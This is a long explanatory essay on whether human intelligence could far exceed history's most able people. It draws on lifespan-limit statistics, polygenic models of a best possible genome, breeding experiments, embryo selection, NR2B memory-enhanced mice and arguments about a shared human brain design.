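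A power law gives a very different answer. Alfred Lotka's early count of scientific papers suggested that the number of authors with exactly *n* papers falls roughly as 1/*n*², so the number with at least *n* falls roughly as 1/*n*. If ability followed the same pattern and 30 people had been at least as capable as von Neumann, three of them should have been at least ten times as capable as he was. That is about what Cannell expected, so the earlier factor of about 20 applies if we would have noticed all three. With a steeper tail, where people ten times as capable are a hundred times rarer, the expected number drops to 0.3 and the factor to 1.35.

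So Cannell's version works best if ability itself, and not just output, has a power-law tail. There is little evidence that it does. Shockley's mechanism produces hugely unequal output from modest differences in each component ability, and early success widens the gap further by bringing money, students and collaborators. Output is also limited by the length of a working life, perhaps fifty years. If one scientist had used those years about as fully as anyone can, no rival, however able, could produce ten times as much.

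### The dispute over the maximum human lifespan

Demographers have spent years studying a similar problem with human lifespan, for which they have a much better unit of measurement. The longest verified life is that of Jeanne Calment, a Frenchwoman who died in 1997 aged 122 years and 164 days. Her record still stood in September 2026, when the oldest living person was 117 (Saunders, 2026, *This is the oldest person in the world alive today*). Does almost thirty years without a new record mean that human lifespan has a limit?

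Xiao Dong, Brandon Milholland and Jan Vijg concluded in 2016 that human lifespan has a limit. They studied people in the US, France, Japan and the UK who died at 110 or older between 1968 and 2006. According to Albert Einstein College of Medicine's *Maximum Human Lifespan Has Already Been Reached, Einstein Researchers Conclude* (2016), the highest age at death rose quickly until the early 1990s and then levelled off around 1995. The researchers put the average maximum at 115 years, treated Jeanne Calment, who died at 122, as a statistical outlier, and estimated the chance of anyone reaching 125 in a given year at less than 1 in 10,000.

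Five groups published formal rebuttals in 2017 (The Scientist, *Evidence for Human Lifespan Limit Contested*). Rootzén and Zholud (2017), in *Human life is unlimited*, point out that the data for the four countries covered different years, so the number of deaths in the combined set varied from 0 to 42 a year. The highest age rose and fell with that number, because more deaths mean more chances of a very old one. The apparent plateau came when the set included fewer deaths. Newman and Easteal (2017), in *The dynamic upper limit of human lifespan*, also blame varying sample sizes, along with rounding errors.

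Rootzén and Zholud then analysed 566 carefully verified lives of 110 years or more. They found that the chance of surviving another year was about 47% and did not change detectably with age. If that chance stays constant, lifespan has no ceiling, but enormous ages are still very improbable. They forecast that the highest age at death over the following 25 years would probably be between 119 and 128. In *Is there a cap on longevity?*, Belzile, Davison and colleagues (2021) calculate that a person of 110 has roughly a one-in-a-million chance of reaching 130. The record looks as if it has reached a limit because each further increase is so unlikely, much as with a normal distribution of ability.

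To look for a true limit, statisticians fit a curve to everyone above some high threshold instead of watching the record. The curve, called a generalised Pareto distribution, has a scale σ and a shape ξ. If ξ is negative, the distribution ends at

limit = threshold − σ/ξ

and if ξ is zero or positive, it has no end. Robben and Kleinow (2026), in *Socio-demographic inequalities in the maximum human lifespan*, used this method on everyone in Belgium and the Netherlands who had lived past 100. For widowed, Dutch-born women in care homes, σ is about 1.92 and ξ about −0.114, which gives a limit of 100 + 1.92/0.114, or about 116.8 years. Estimates for other groups differed by up to ten years, and the median was about 117.6 in each country.

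That median is almost five years below the age Calment reached. She lived in France, and some of the estimated limits for women living alone are above 120, so her age doesn't necessarily contradict the estimates. But Belzile and colleagues had already warned against using thresholds near 100. The risk of death is still rising at that age and levels off only around 109, so a curve fitted mostly to people just over 100 extends the rise to later ages and almost automatically produces a limit. When they raised the threshold from 105 to 108, their combined estimate of the limit rose from about 135 years to about 147, with no clear upper bound. They conclude that any limit is probably around 130 or higher, and that their data would have had a better than 80% chance of revealing a limit below 130.

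Nobody can do this analysis for intelligence, because it needs thousands of verified cases close to the top, measured in a unit that doesn't depend on rank. Psychologists have a handful of famous names and tests that can't reliably measure ability beyond about 4 SDs above the mean. Fitting a curve to ordinary high scorers and extending it to von Neumann would repeat the mistake of estimating the maximum human lifespan from people aged 100, and the extrapolation would be relatively much longer.

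The long wait since Calment can also be explained without a limit on lifespan. McCarthy and Wang (2023), in *Mortality postponement and compression at older ages in human cohorts*, examined death rates by year of birth in 19 industrialised countries. They found that people born between about 1900 and 1950 are dying later than earlier trends would suggest, but most are still too young to break the record. They expect the record to rise, perhaps significantly, in the coming decades. The highest level of ability seen so far could also be surpassed, since a large share of all the people who have ever had a good education are alive today and many haven't finished their careers.

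A 2026 study, *Somatic mutations impose an entropic upper bound on human lifespan*, instead uses the biology of ageing to argue for a limit. It estimates how long people would live if medicine removed every cause of ageing except the random DNA damage that builds up in cells. Hughes (2026), in *We've found the true limit on how long humans can live*, reports the estimate as typically 146 to 194 years, with some people possibly passing 550. This limit applies to bodies that medicine has greatly improved, so it resembles a neural ceiling more than a gene-pool ceiling. If the estimate is right, even people with typical lifespans in such bodies would live more than twenty years longer than anyone on record.

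## How much of what human genes could produce has any one person shown?

Any one person has probably shown only a small part of what human genes could produce. Thousands of common gene variants affect intelligence, each by a tiny amount, and nearly everyone inherits a random mixture of helpful and unhelpful ones. In a simple model with 10,000 places in the genome, the best possible combination is about 141 standard deviations above the average, while the luckiest person ever born would be about 7 above it. More realistic assumptions make the first figure much smaller, but seldom as low as 7. The main doubt is whether effects that add up among living people would keep adding up so far beyond the range of those people.

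### Common variants and rare mutations

Geneticists look for variants linked to intelligence by reading hundreds of thousands of places in many people's DNA. At each place, they check whether people with one variant score higher on average than people with the other. A common variant typically goes with a difference of less than a tenth of an SD, so these studies need very large samples. Deary and colleagues report that the first such study of intelligence with more than 3,000 participants, in 2011, found no variants. The largest so far, published by van den Berg and colleagues in October 2026, covered 490,700 people and found 620.

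Van den Berg and colleagues also looked for rare mutations that disable or damage a gene. They found 26 genes in which carriers of such mutations have unusual scores, and in all 26 the scores are lower, typically by 0.25 to 1 SD. For each gene, only 19 to 219 people in the sample carried such a mutation.

Wainschtein, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Estimation and mapping of the missing heritability of human phenotypes*, analyzed the complete genomes of 347,630 people in UK Biobank. They estimated that genetic differences accounted for 33% of the variation in scores on a short reasoning test, compared with 41% when they estimated it from relatives. Across this test and 33 other traits, common variants accounted for an average of 68% of the heritability estimated from relatives, and rare variants for 20%. If intelligence is typical, common variants account for about three times as much of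 the variation as rare ones. Rare variants in the parts of DNA that code for proteins seem to matter least. Malawsky, Koko and colleagues (2026), in *Common and rare genetic variant associations with cognitive performance across development*, cite an estimate that these variants explain about 1% of the variation among adults.

The 33% heritability estimate is well below the 60–80% from twin and sibling studies. Part of the gap comes from the test, which has only 13 or 14 questions. When people take it twice, their scores correlate at about 0.6, and random error makes any trait look less heritable. If all the inconsistency were error, correcting for it would raise the 33% to about 55%. The Infinitesimal's *The missing heritability question is now (mostly) answered* also attributes some of the gap to the environments that relatives share, which comparisons of relatives pick up along with genes.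 According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Good News Is That One Side Has Definitively Won*, both sides in the dispute over heritability accept the new study but disagree about what it shows.

These figures help answer Vivek's challenge to Cannell about harmful mutations. Cannell's argument is strongest if brains share one good design and differ mainly in their *mutation load*, the slightly harmful mutations each person carries. Rare mutations do real damage, but common variants account for most of the genetic differences. Some of those common variants may be old, mildly harmful mutations, so mutation load could explain more of the differences than rare mutations alone do.

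### The genes of very able people

Exceptional ability could have different genetic causes from ordinary ability. The psychologist David Lykken suggested that genius comes from rare combinations of genes that do little separately. If he was right, identical twins would be more than twice as similar in exceptional ability as fraternal twins, because identical twins share the whole combination and other siblings usually don't.

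Shakeshaft, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2015), in *Thinking positively*, looked for this pattern in the test scores of 3 million Swedish men. These were nearly all the men who turned 18 between 1968 and 2010, when military service was compulsory and everyone called up took the tests. The data included about 355,000 pairs of brothers and 9,000 pairs of twins. The top 5%, who had IQs above about 125, averaged 1.98 SDs above the mean. Their non-twin brothers averaged 0.81 SDs above the mean, their fraternal twins 0.95 and their identical twins 1.39.

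Identical twins kept 70% of the advantage and fraternal twins 48%. The first figure is much less than twice the second, so it gives no sign of special combinations of genes. From such figures, Shakeshaft and colleagues estimated that genes explain about 40% of the gap between the top group and everyone else, and that the same genes are at work as in the rest of the population. For differences across the whole sample, the estimate was 58%. They warn that couples tend to resemble each other in intelligence, which could hide some effects of gene combinations. The top 5% is also far below von Neumann's level. Researchers would need a country of 80 million people to find just 200 pairs of twins at the level of one person in 4,000.

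In *A genome-wide analysis of putative functional and exonic variation*, Spain, Pedroso and colleagues (2015) compared 3,253 ordinary people from Minnesota with 1,409 Americans whose college entrance test results at age 12 put them in about the top 0.03%. They found no protein-altering variant that reliably distinguished the two groups. The strongest candidate explained only 0.16% of the variation, and they could not confirm it in other samples. All the variants together explained at most 17.4%.

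There was also a hint of mutation load. Among rare variants with a suggestive link to ability, 3.4 were more frequent in the gifted group for every one more frequent in the controls. The study's design would have produced a ratio of 6.4 by chance, so rare variants seem to lower intelligence more often than they raise it.

IQ scores this high are unreliable. Spain and colleagues converted this group's entrance test results into an average IQ of 176. But the top 0.03% of a normal curve begins at about 151, and *Fine mapping genetic associations between the HLA region and extremely high intelligence* describes nearly the same people as having IQs above 147.

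### A model of the best possible genome

Neither study found genes for genius. If very able people just have more of the ordinary helpful variants, we can calculate how many more anyone could have.

Suppose that *n* places in the genome affect intelligence. Each has a helpful and an unhelpful variant, both equally common, and every helpful copy adds the same amount. Since people have two copies of each place, they have 2*n* copies in all, and each copy has an even chance of being the helpful one. The average person has *n* helpful copies, and the SD is √(*n*/2), as it would be for the number of heads in 2*n* coin tosses. The best genome has 2*n* helpful copies, which is *n* more than average, so its distance above the average in genetic SDs is

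*n* ÷ √(*n*/2) = √(2*n*)

With 10,000 places in the genome, the average person has 10,000 helpful copies out of 20,000, the SD is about 71 copies, and the best genome is 141 SDs above average. A person 7 SDs above average would have about 10,495 helpful copies, or 52.5% of the total. So nearly half the copies in even the luckiest genome ever would be unhelpful, just as 20,000 coin tosses never come close to all heads. The chance that a given child gets the best genome is about 1 in 10⁶⁰⁰⁰, so it would almost certainly not appear even in a hundred billion births.

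The result holds even with far fewer than 10,000 places. The best genome would be 45 SDs above average with 1,000 places and 14 SDs above with 100. It would fall to 7 SDs only if there were about 25 places, but researchers have already found 620 variants.

Unequal effects lower the ceiling, because a few large effects produce much of the spread between people but a smaller share of the total anyone could gain. We can allow for this by replacing *n* with an effective number, the squared sum of the effects divided by the sum of their squares. If the effects follow an exponential distribution, in which small effects greatly outnumber large ones, the effective number is half of *n*, and the ceiling falls from 141 SDs to 100.

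Unequal frequencies can matter far more. If a share *p* of all copies are helpful, the distance becomes √(2*n*(1 − *p*)/*p*). With 10,000 places, this gives:

| Share of copies that are helpful | Unhelpful copies in an average person | Best genome, in genetic SDs above average |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18,000 | 424 |
| 50% | 10,000 | 141 |
| 90% | 2,000 | 47 |
| 99% | 200 | 14 |
| 99.9% | 20 | 4.5 |

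The last row describes a world in which Cannell would be right. People would differ only in how many rare faults they had, with an average of 20, and about one person in 500 million would have none. Among 117 billion births, there would have been about 240 such people, all at the gene-pool ceiling and with the same genetic ability. But common variants appear to cause most of the genetic differences between people, so the real world is probably closer to the middle rows. Even if common variants caused only half of the genetic variation, that half alone would put the ceiling at about 100 SDs in the equal-frequency model.

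These are genetic SDs, which are smaller than SDs of ability because upbringing and luck also make people differ. A genetic SD equals √*h*² SDs of ability, where *h*² is the heritability. The 141 genetic SDs would equal 81 SDs of ability if heritability is 0.33, and about 110 if it is 0.6. The dispute over heritability therefore changes the answer, but either value puts the ceiling far above anyone who has lived. We expect the person with the highest ability ever to be about 6.7 SDs above average, and upbringing and luck will have contributed to that. If heritability is 0.6, that person's genome should be only about 5.2 genetic SDs above average, or less than 4% of the way to the best possible one.

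### Hsu's 100 standard deviations

The physicist Stephen Hsu popularized this kind of calculation. In *On the genetic architecture of intelligence and other quantitative traits* (2014), he assumed about 10,000 variants and reasoned that one SD corresponds to roughly the square root of that number, or 100 extra helpful variants. Von Neumann, whom he puts at perhaps 6 SDs above average, would then have had about 600 more than the average person. Someone with nearly all the helpful variants would be about 100 SDs above average. In the *Nautilus* article *Super-Intelligent Humans Are Coming*, Hsu translated this into IQs "of order 1,000", if scores that high had any meaning.

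Hsu's evidence for the figure of 10,000 variants was weak. He compared pairs of people in a sample of several thousand and estimated that a difference of one SD in ability went with about 40 extra differences in DNA. But the random error was 50 to 100 differences, larger than the estimate itself. He regarded 10,000 as close to an upper limit because a much larger number of variants should have produced an effect clearly larger than the random error.

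Hsu's estimate of 100 SDs also leaves out how common the variants are. He includes this in an example elsewhere in the paper, where the harmful variant makes up 10% of the copies. An average person then has 1,000 harmful variants, and someone 3 SDs above average has 900. Each SD therefore corresponds to about 33 variants, and removing all 1,000 would raise a person by about 30 SDs, not 100. That seems the better estimate on his own assumptions. Even 30 SDs is more than four times as far above average as anyone is likely to have been.

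### Breeding beyond the natural range

Plant and animal breeders have taken many traits far outside their natural range. They mate the best individuals of each generation with one another, which gradually combines helpful genetic variants that were scattered among many ancestors. After enough generations, the average individual is better than the best of the original population. Humans have never mated so selectively for so long.

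The longest-running example is a maize experiment in Illinois that began near the end of the nineteenth century and has lasted for more than 100 generations. Hsu quotes the geneticist James Crow, who reported that the strains bred for high and low oil content were about 32 of the original SDs apart. The high-oil strain was still improving, with no sign that it was running out of variation. Because breeders pushed the two strains in opposite directions, the high-oil strain has moved less than 32 SDs from where it began. Some of the progress may also have come from new mutations, which raise the gene-pool ceiling instead of showing where it was at the start.

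Nautilus reports that broiler chickens, the kind raised for meat, have more than quadrupled in size since 1957. Hsu says that wild hens lay roughly one egg a month while farm hens lay almost one a day, and he suspects that no wild chicken ever laid at the modern rate. Someone who had observed every wild hen in history and reasoned as Cannell does would have concluded that hens were close to their limit.

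Such progress can also end. A hen takes about a day to form an egg, so further variants for frequent laying can now add very little, however many remain in the gene pool. Fast-growing broilers are prone to lameness and heart failure, and they survive because farmers look after them. Intelligence may also be harder to increase than oil or meat, because it requires the brain's parts to work together, not just more of one substance.

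### The race car objection

The biologist P. Z. Myers attacked Hsu's idea in Freethought Blogs' *Superbrains will not come out of a test tube*. He compares Hsu to a novice who designs a car by going through the parts one at a time and always choosing whichever option makes it faster. The result would have no comfortable seats or safety equipment, and might be impossible to steer. Ten thousand genes would be half of all human genes, Myers points out, and many of them must do other jobs in the body. (Hsu was counting variants, and one gene can contain several, but it is true that many genes have more than one job.)

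The psychiatrist Scott Alexander replied in *Myers’ Race Car Versus The General Fitness Factor*, a Slate Star Codex post he labelled as speculation. He thought the objection made perfect sense but seemed to be wrong. If genes for intelligence usually did harm elsewhere, intelligent people should be less healthy than others, but they tend to live longer, be taller and fitter, and have less heart disease. Someone with an IQ of 115 is about 20% more likely to reach age 76 than someone with an IQ of 100. Alexander cites research that attributes most of the link between intelligence and lifespan to genes.

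He suggests several reasons why good traits might go together. One is mutation load, since the same harmful mutations could damage the brain, the heart and everything else. Another is that some variants had drawbacks that no longer matter much, such as a greater need for food. He adds that if mutation load were the whole explanation, it might be enough to build a genome with the most common variant at every position, without finding out which variants affect intelligence.

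Alexander's reply works well for the range of intelligence found in people today, but he concedes that it may not hold at an IQ of 200 or 300. Suppose ten genes protect the heart, and each has a variant that trades some of that protection for intelligence. A person could safely carry one of these variants, but not all ten.

In the model, we can learn little about this danger from natural outliers. If 500 of the 10,000 places involve such a trade-off, the average person has 500 risky copies out of 1,000. Someone 7 SDs above average in genes for intelligence has about 525, and the best genome has all 1,000. Nearly all of the harm would therefore be invisible in even the most intelligent people who have lived. But a genome with the average number of risky copies and only helpful copies everywhere else would still be 134 SDs above average. Even if half of all the places were too dangerous to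 change, changing the other half would put a genome 71 SDs above average. So side effects could make Hsu's maximum unreachable and still leave the highest safe level far above von Neumann, provided that the variants' effects on intelligence add up.

### Do the effects keep adding up?

Additive models describe living people well, but this does not prove that the underlying biology is additive. Lassen, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) note in *Deviations from genetic additivity driven by rare variants at biobank scale* that such models work very well for common variants even when the true effects are not additive. They examined 21 genes in which disabling mutations reduce the amount of protein the gene makes. For six of them, losing both copies did not have twice the effect of losing one.

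Hsu offers an explanation of how genetic variants can interact even though their effects mostly add up. If harmful variants are rare, two that interact will seldom occur in the same person. Most people differ by scattered single variants, and the effects of these add up.

This explanation makes some extrapolations safer than others. If the best genome is mostly the common version with the rare faults removed, nearly every pair of its variants already occurs together in millions of people. But if reaching the ceiling means collecting thousands of uncommon helpful variants, that genome will contain many combinations nobody has ever had, and we currently have very little evidence about how those variants would work together.

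Diminishing returns would also be hard to detect. Suppose ability follows the additive score closely near the average but levels off towards a limit 20 SDs above it, along the curve 20 × (1 − e^(−*x*/20)), where *x* is the additive score in SDs of ability. At a score of 3 SDs, actual ability would be about 2.8 SDs, a shortfall of only 3 IQ points, and no existing study of intelligence could rule out such a curve. Yet a genome with an additive score of 141 SDs would produce an ability of just under 20 SDs.

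Height is easier to test than intelligence because a tape measure is as accurate for very tall people as for everyone else. *Identification and analysis of individuals who deviate from their genetically-predicted phenotype* predicted height by adding up the effects of 3,198 variants. This additive model explained 32% of the differences in height among 158,951 people, and only 244 of them departed clearly from its predictions. *Common Variants Show Predicted Polygenic Effects on Height in the Tails* looked at 1,214 people from roughly the tallest and shortest 1.5% of two large groups. The tall people had about as many height-increasing variants as an additive model predicted, but the shortest had more, so something else, perhaps rare mutations, had made some of them short.

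The basketball player Shawn Bradley is about 7 SDs taller than average, which allows a test much further from the average. If his height came from a single unusual mutation or a special combination of genes, adding up the effects of common variants should not identify him as unusually tall. Sexton, Ebbert and colleagues (2018), in *Common DNA Variants Accurately Rank an Individual of Extreme Height*, found that common variants do correctly rank him as extremely tall. If a genetic score explains 32% of the variation in height, a man as tall as Bradley should have a score about 4 SDs above average, rather than 7, because such scores miss many of the causes of height.

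Bradley's case is good evidence that additive effects can push a trait to the edge of the human range, but he is one man, and ranking him correctly is a weaker test than predicting his exact height. His case and the maize experiment together make it hard to believe that effects stop adding up just beyond the most intelligent people alive, but neither shows what would happen to a brain at 30 SDs.

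### From predicting intelligence to changing it

A variant can predict intelligence without causing it. It may lie so close on the DNA to the variant that does that people usually inherit both. It may also affect how parents bring up their children, or be more common in parts of a country with better schools. Wainschtein and colleagues found that their first estimates for intelligence were too high because genetic differences followed the geography of the United Kingdom.

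Malawsky and colleagues compared children with their own parents in 4,968 families, using genetic scores built from studies of how long people stay in education. Once they took the parents' scores into account, the link between a child's score and IQ became much weaker but did not disappear. In the 958 families where they could check rare damaging mutations, they found no significant weakening of the link between those mutations and IQ.

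All this makes the gene-pool ceiling much harder to reach but doesn't remove it, because the ceiling depends on the variants that actually affect intelligence, whether or not anyone can identify them. Gene editing would work only on those variants, and each edit would have a very small effect. In the equal-effects model, raising a person's genetic score by one SD takes about 71 edits.

Choosing among embryos is easier because embryos with the predictive variant usually have the real cause as well. Parents who use IVF can have their embryos scored and implant the one with the highest score. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* estimates that picking the best of ten would gain at most 9 IQ points even with a perfect reading of the common variants, and about 3 with the scores available in 2016. After allowing for embryos that fail to implant or miscarry, the expected gain was less than one point.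 (The first baby chosen with such scores was born in 2020.)

A simple calculation reproduces the limit of 9 points. The best of ten random draws is on average 1.54 SDs above the mean, and genetic differences between full siblings are about √½ times as large as those between unrelated people. If a score explains a share *r* of the differences in IQ, the gain is therefore about 15 × 1.54 × √(*r*/2) points, or about 9 when *r* is 0.33. In 2026, van den Berg and colleagues estimated that common variants account for a share of only 0.16 to 0.22, which lowers the limit to between 6.5 and 8 points, although their larger sample did improve actual predictions both between and within families. In Nautilus, Hsu forecast a gain of 15 points or more from about ten embryos, but that would require a score that explained 84% of the differences, more than even twin studies attribute to genes.

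A single round of selection can only use variants the two parents have. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* also describes a method, not yet possible, in which scientists would turn cells from the chosen embryos into eggs and sperm and repeat the process for many generations in the laboratory. This would do for humans what the Illinois breeders did for maize. The essay predicts very large gains but lists the effects of going many SDs above average as unclear.

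### The rise in test scores

The rise in test scores that Flynn noticed shows how much the environment matters. Hsu puts the rise at about 30 points, or 2 SDs, over a century in some cases. People had far less schooling at the start of that period. American adults in 1900 had spent about seven years in school on average, and a quarter had spent four or fewer. Average height in European countries also rose by almost 2 SDs as food and hygiene improved, even though height is highly heritable.

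Researchers disagree about whether people became more intelligent. Hsu points out that the largest gains were in the skills that modern life exercises most. Flynn thought it was "the wrong question" to ask whether the gains were in intelligence, because some mental skills had improved greatly while others had hardly changed. He believed people in 1900 applied their minds to practical, everyday matters, whereas people today are used to abstract and hypothetical problems. If he is right, a rise of 2 SDs in test scores does not mean the average person became 2 SDs better at thinking in general.

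Myers goes further and says that most differences in intelligence come from education and opportunity, not genes. This describes the difference between 1900 and today well, but it fits less well with the Swedish results, in which genes accounted for more than half of the differences among young men who grew up in the same country. Where nearly everyone goes to school, schooling still raises everyone's scores but explains less of the differences between them.

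The rise means that the same genes can produce quite different levels of ability, so the gene-pool ceiling depends on the environment. A gain of 2 SDs is large compared with the differences between most people, but small compared with the 30 SDs that follow from Hsu's example.

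## Could someone be born with a new kind of mental ability?

A person probably couldn't be born with a new kind of mental ability if it needed many new genes that only work together. Sexual reproduction shuffles genes in every generation, so either nearly everyone has any given piece of complex mental machinery or nobody does. People differ mainly in how their shared machinery is tuned, so even 100 billion births have produced only a small part of the range of minds that neurons could form. A single mutation can still have a large effect, though most large effects are harmful.

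### Why everyone has the same machinery

Tooby and Cosmides (1990), in *On the Universality of Human Nature and the Uniqueness of the Individual*, argue that all human brains share a basic design, for the same reason that other organs do. No two stomachs have exactly the same size and shape, for example, but their basic design is the same. Building an organ takes hundreds or thousands of genes, and a child gets a random half of each parent's. If parents had organs of different designs, their children would get some parts of each. The parts can fit together reliably only if everyone has the genes for all of them.

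An organism can be compared to a car engine. Small changes to one part make the engine run a little better or worse, but a radically different part will stop it unless an engineer redesigns the connecting parts too. Mutations are random, so they almost never produce a matching set of changes.

Yudkowsky (2006) gives an example. Suppose an ability needs ten parts, each part needs its own gene, and half the population carries each gene. The chance of having all ten is (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. A person who has one of the genes has a 1 in 512 chance of having the other nine. If the complete ability gave its owners 5% more children, each gene would give its carriers an average advantage of only 0.01%. In a population of 10,000 breeding adults, roughly the size geneticists infer for much of human prehistory, chance largely outweighs an advantage that small.

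Still, one birth in 1,024 would be a great many people. The result depends heavily on how common the genes are:

| Share of people who carry each gene | Chance of having all ten | Expected among 117 billion births |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 1,024 | 114 million |
| 10% | 1 in 10 billion | 12 |
| 1% | 1 in 10²⁰ | 0.000000001 |

So the argument shows only that selection could not have prepared such a combination, not that one could never occur by luck. Genes can become common by chance, or because they have some other useful effect, but then nothing has shaped the ten to work together. The ability would also be hard to pass on. If a person with the ability had one copy of each gene and their partner had none, each child would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of inheriting all ten.

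Complex machinery evolves one part at a time. Yudkowsky's essay *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)* describes a gene B that gives a 5% advantage, but only to carriers of another gene, A. When 1% of the population has A, B's average advantage is 0.05%, and a new copy of B has about a 0.1% chance of eventually spreading to everyone. Once everyone has A, that chance is about 10%. Each part therefore has to be common before selection can strongly favor the next one. At any time, a few people may have the newest part, but nobody has a whole new organ.

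Men and women do have large, coordinated differences, but both sexes carry nearly all the genes for both designs, and a gene on the Y chromosome acts as a switch between them. A switch like this can only turn on a design that is already there in the genes. Some animals instead inherit many genes as a block. In ruffs, a kind of wading bird, a reversed stretch of chromosome keeps around a hundred genes together, and males that have it look and behave differently from other males. Tooby and Cosmides wrote in 1990 that nobody had observed even 20 interacting human genes inherited together like this. Geneticists have since found reversed stretches with dozens of genes in humans too, but none is known to produce a different kind of mind.

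Population size also matters. According to the Simons Foundation, Daniel Weissman has shown that sets of interdependent parts arise most often in large populations. Humans have been numerous for only a few hundred generations, so this effect may matter more for the future than for people already born.

### What the births have explored

Tooby and Cosmides suggest that parasites are the reason people have so many genetic differences even though their brains share one design. In their account, parasites adapt to the proteins most common among their hosts, so people with rare proteins are safer. Tooby and Cosmides describe three houses with the same layout, one of wood, one of brick and one of stone. The people inside notice little difference, but termites that eat the first house cannot move on to the second. On this theory, most inherited mental differences are side effects of a defence against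 disease and are neither faults nor improvements. That would weaken Cannell's claim that people differ mainly in how many harmful mutations they carry.

Tooby and Cosmides also offer a thought experiment that fits Cannell's argument better. Suppose all brains start out identical, and each then receives 10,000 microscopic injuries and a few larger ones in random places. The least injured brains would show roughly what the common design can do, but very little about other designs. Similarly, someone who tested every engine from Cannell's factory could learn the limit of that model without learning anything about jet engines.

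Studies of heritability have the same limitation, since they measure only differences between people. Nearly everyone is born with two legs, so the number of legs has a heritability of about zero, even though we have legs because of our genes. Likewise, Hsu's estimates are based on additive variation among people whose brains share one design, so they don't include the genes that a brain of another design would need.

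Natural selection has left many designs untried too. In his reply to Chollet, which MIRI published, Yudkowsky points out that no animal has steel bones or wheels for limbs, because no easy series of small improvements leads to them. Engineers use both steel and wheels, and there may be similarly good ways of arranging neurons that evolution can't easily reach.

### The mice with better memories

Small changes to mechanisms that all humans share can still have large effects. *The Psychological Diversity of Mankind*, an essay by Kaj Sotala, draws on a disputed book by Gregory Cochran and Henry Harpending. They accept that humans have probably not had time to evolve new complex adaptations since leaving their ancestral environment, but argue that minor ones can spread quickly and have powerful effects. For example, all babies can digest milk, and in dairying populations a single genetic change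 lets many people keep digesting it as adults.

In 1999 the neurobiologist Joe Tsien and colleagues did something similar with memory in mice. Scientific American's *Making Smart Mice* reports that they altered a single gene and named the strain Doogie. The gene, NR2B, makes part of the NMDA receptor, which is found at the connections between nerve cells. The receptor opens only when a chemical signal arrives while the receiving cell is already active, so it can detect that two events happened together and help the brain strengthen the connection. Receptors with the NR2B part stay open longer, and young animals have more of them. Tsien's mice made extra NR2B in the forebrain.

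Lee (2014) reports in a review, *Genes and signaling pathways involved in memory enhancement in mutant mice*, that mice with extra NR2B were better than their ordinary littermates at remembering where a platform was hidden under water. They also had stronger memories of places and sounds that had come with an electric shock, and they learned faster that the danger had passed. The advantage lasted into old age. *Forebrain NR2B Overexpression Facilitating the Prefrontal Cortex Long-Term Potentiation* (Cui, Jin and colleagues, 2011) later reported better working memory, and *Genetic Overexpression of NR2B Subunit Enhances Social Recognition Memory* reported better memory for other animals. *Genetic Enhancement of Memory and Long-Term Potentiation but Not CA1 Long-Term Depression* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2009) found that extra NR2B improved memory in rats too.

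These are real gains from one gene, and Lee lists 47 kinds of mutant mouse with improved memory. But Lee also notes that most engineered mutations in brain genes make mice worse at learning. All the improvements are in abilities that mice already had.

The extra NR2B also had a drawback. *Genetic enhancement of inflammatory pain by forebrain NR2B overexpression* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2001) found that the mice reacted normally to brief pain but more strongly to inflammation. *Investigation of Molecular Mechanism of Chronic Pain in the Anterior Cingulate Cortex* describes a test in which they were more sensitive to touch than ordinary mice one and three days after an injection that caused inflammation. The forebrain areas with extra NR2B include some that process pain, and drugs that block NR2B reduced this kind of sensitivity. Other mutants in Lee's review became less flexible. One strain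 learned the platform's position as quickly as normal mice but was worse at learning a new position when the experimenters moved it.

Nobody has tried the experiment on people, but some are born with changes to the human version of the gene, GRIN2B. *GRIN2B-related neurodevelopmental disorders* describes 105 people with variants that doctors consider harmful. All of them had delayed development or intellectual disability, and 43 of the 81 with information about epilepsy had seizures. People with harmless or helpful variants would not be in such a group, so these figures don't show how often a change to GRIN2B does harm. However, more receptor activity is clearly not always better, since *Patient perspectives on new therapies for genetic diseases* notes that some harmful variants increase it and others reduce it, with mostly overlapping symptoms.

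### Why large mutations usually do harm

The geneticist Ronald Fisher gave a general explanation in 1930. His *geometric model* treats an organism as a point in a space with one dimension for every trait. The best combination of traits is another point in that space. A mutation moves the organism some distance in a random direction, and helps only if it brings the organism closer to the best point.

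A mutation that affects only one trait can move it in two directions, one of which is toward the best value. When a mutation affects 100 traits, almost every possible direction is mostly sideways, neither toward the best combination of traits nor away from it. A mutation whose size is a twentieth of the distance to that combination still helps about 40% of the time. If its size is half the distance, it helps only about 0.6% of the time, because it improves a few traits and worsens many others.

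Fisher's best point is the combination that leaves the most offspring, but the same reasoning applies to how well a brain solves problems, if that depends on many settings at once. This reasoning fits van den Berg and colleagues' finding that damaging mutations lowered scores in all 26 genes they identified. Disabling a gene is an especially crude change, though, so this isn't a fair sample of all possible mutations. Fisher's model also has only one best point. If there are several combinations that are each better than anything close to them, a brain could be near one while a much better one lies far away, and a random mutation would have almost no chance of reaching it.

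We can roughly estimate how often each possible single-letter change in human DNA has arisen. Each child has about 60 new changes. The genome has about 3 billion letters, and each can change in three ways, so there are about 9 billion possible changes. If all were equally likely, each would have arisen about 800 times among everyone ever born, and about seven times among a billion people with a good childhood and education.

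If changing one letter of DNA could turn an ordinary brain into one far beyond von Neumann's, that change has probably already occurred in someone who went to school. The lack of any such person is fairly good evidence that no single-letter change has this effect, at least when a person has only one copy. It is much weaker evidence against smaller effects, because a mutation that added 3 SDs to an average person's intelligence would produce an IQ of 145, which nobody would find astonishing. It is almost no evidence about sets of ten new changes, since there are about 10⁹³ possible sets.

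### Is there any new kind of ability left?

The physicist David Deutsch thinks not, and his argument in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) draws on the theory of computers. Given enough time and memory, a universal computer can run any program that another computer can, so a better computer only has more speed or memory. Deutsch holds that people are *universal explainers*, able to understand anything that can be explained. If he is right, the hardware of two minds can differ only in speed and memory. An outlier would reach new ideas sooner than other people but could teach those ideas to anyone with enough patience.

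Even then, the outlier would still be impressive. Someone who thought a million times faster than von Neumann would do a year of his thinking in about 32 seconds.

The main reply to Deutsch is that large differences in speed and memory affect what a mind can understand in practice. A person could work through a computer program by hand, but at one step a second, a billion steps would take about 32 years. They might then have the right answer without understanding why it was right. Towell's notebook of 500 variables illustrates the same problem.

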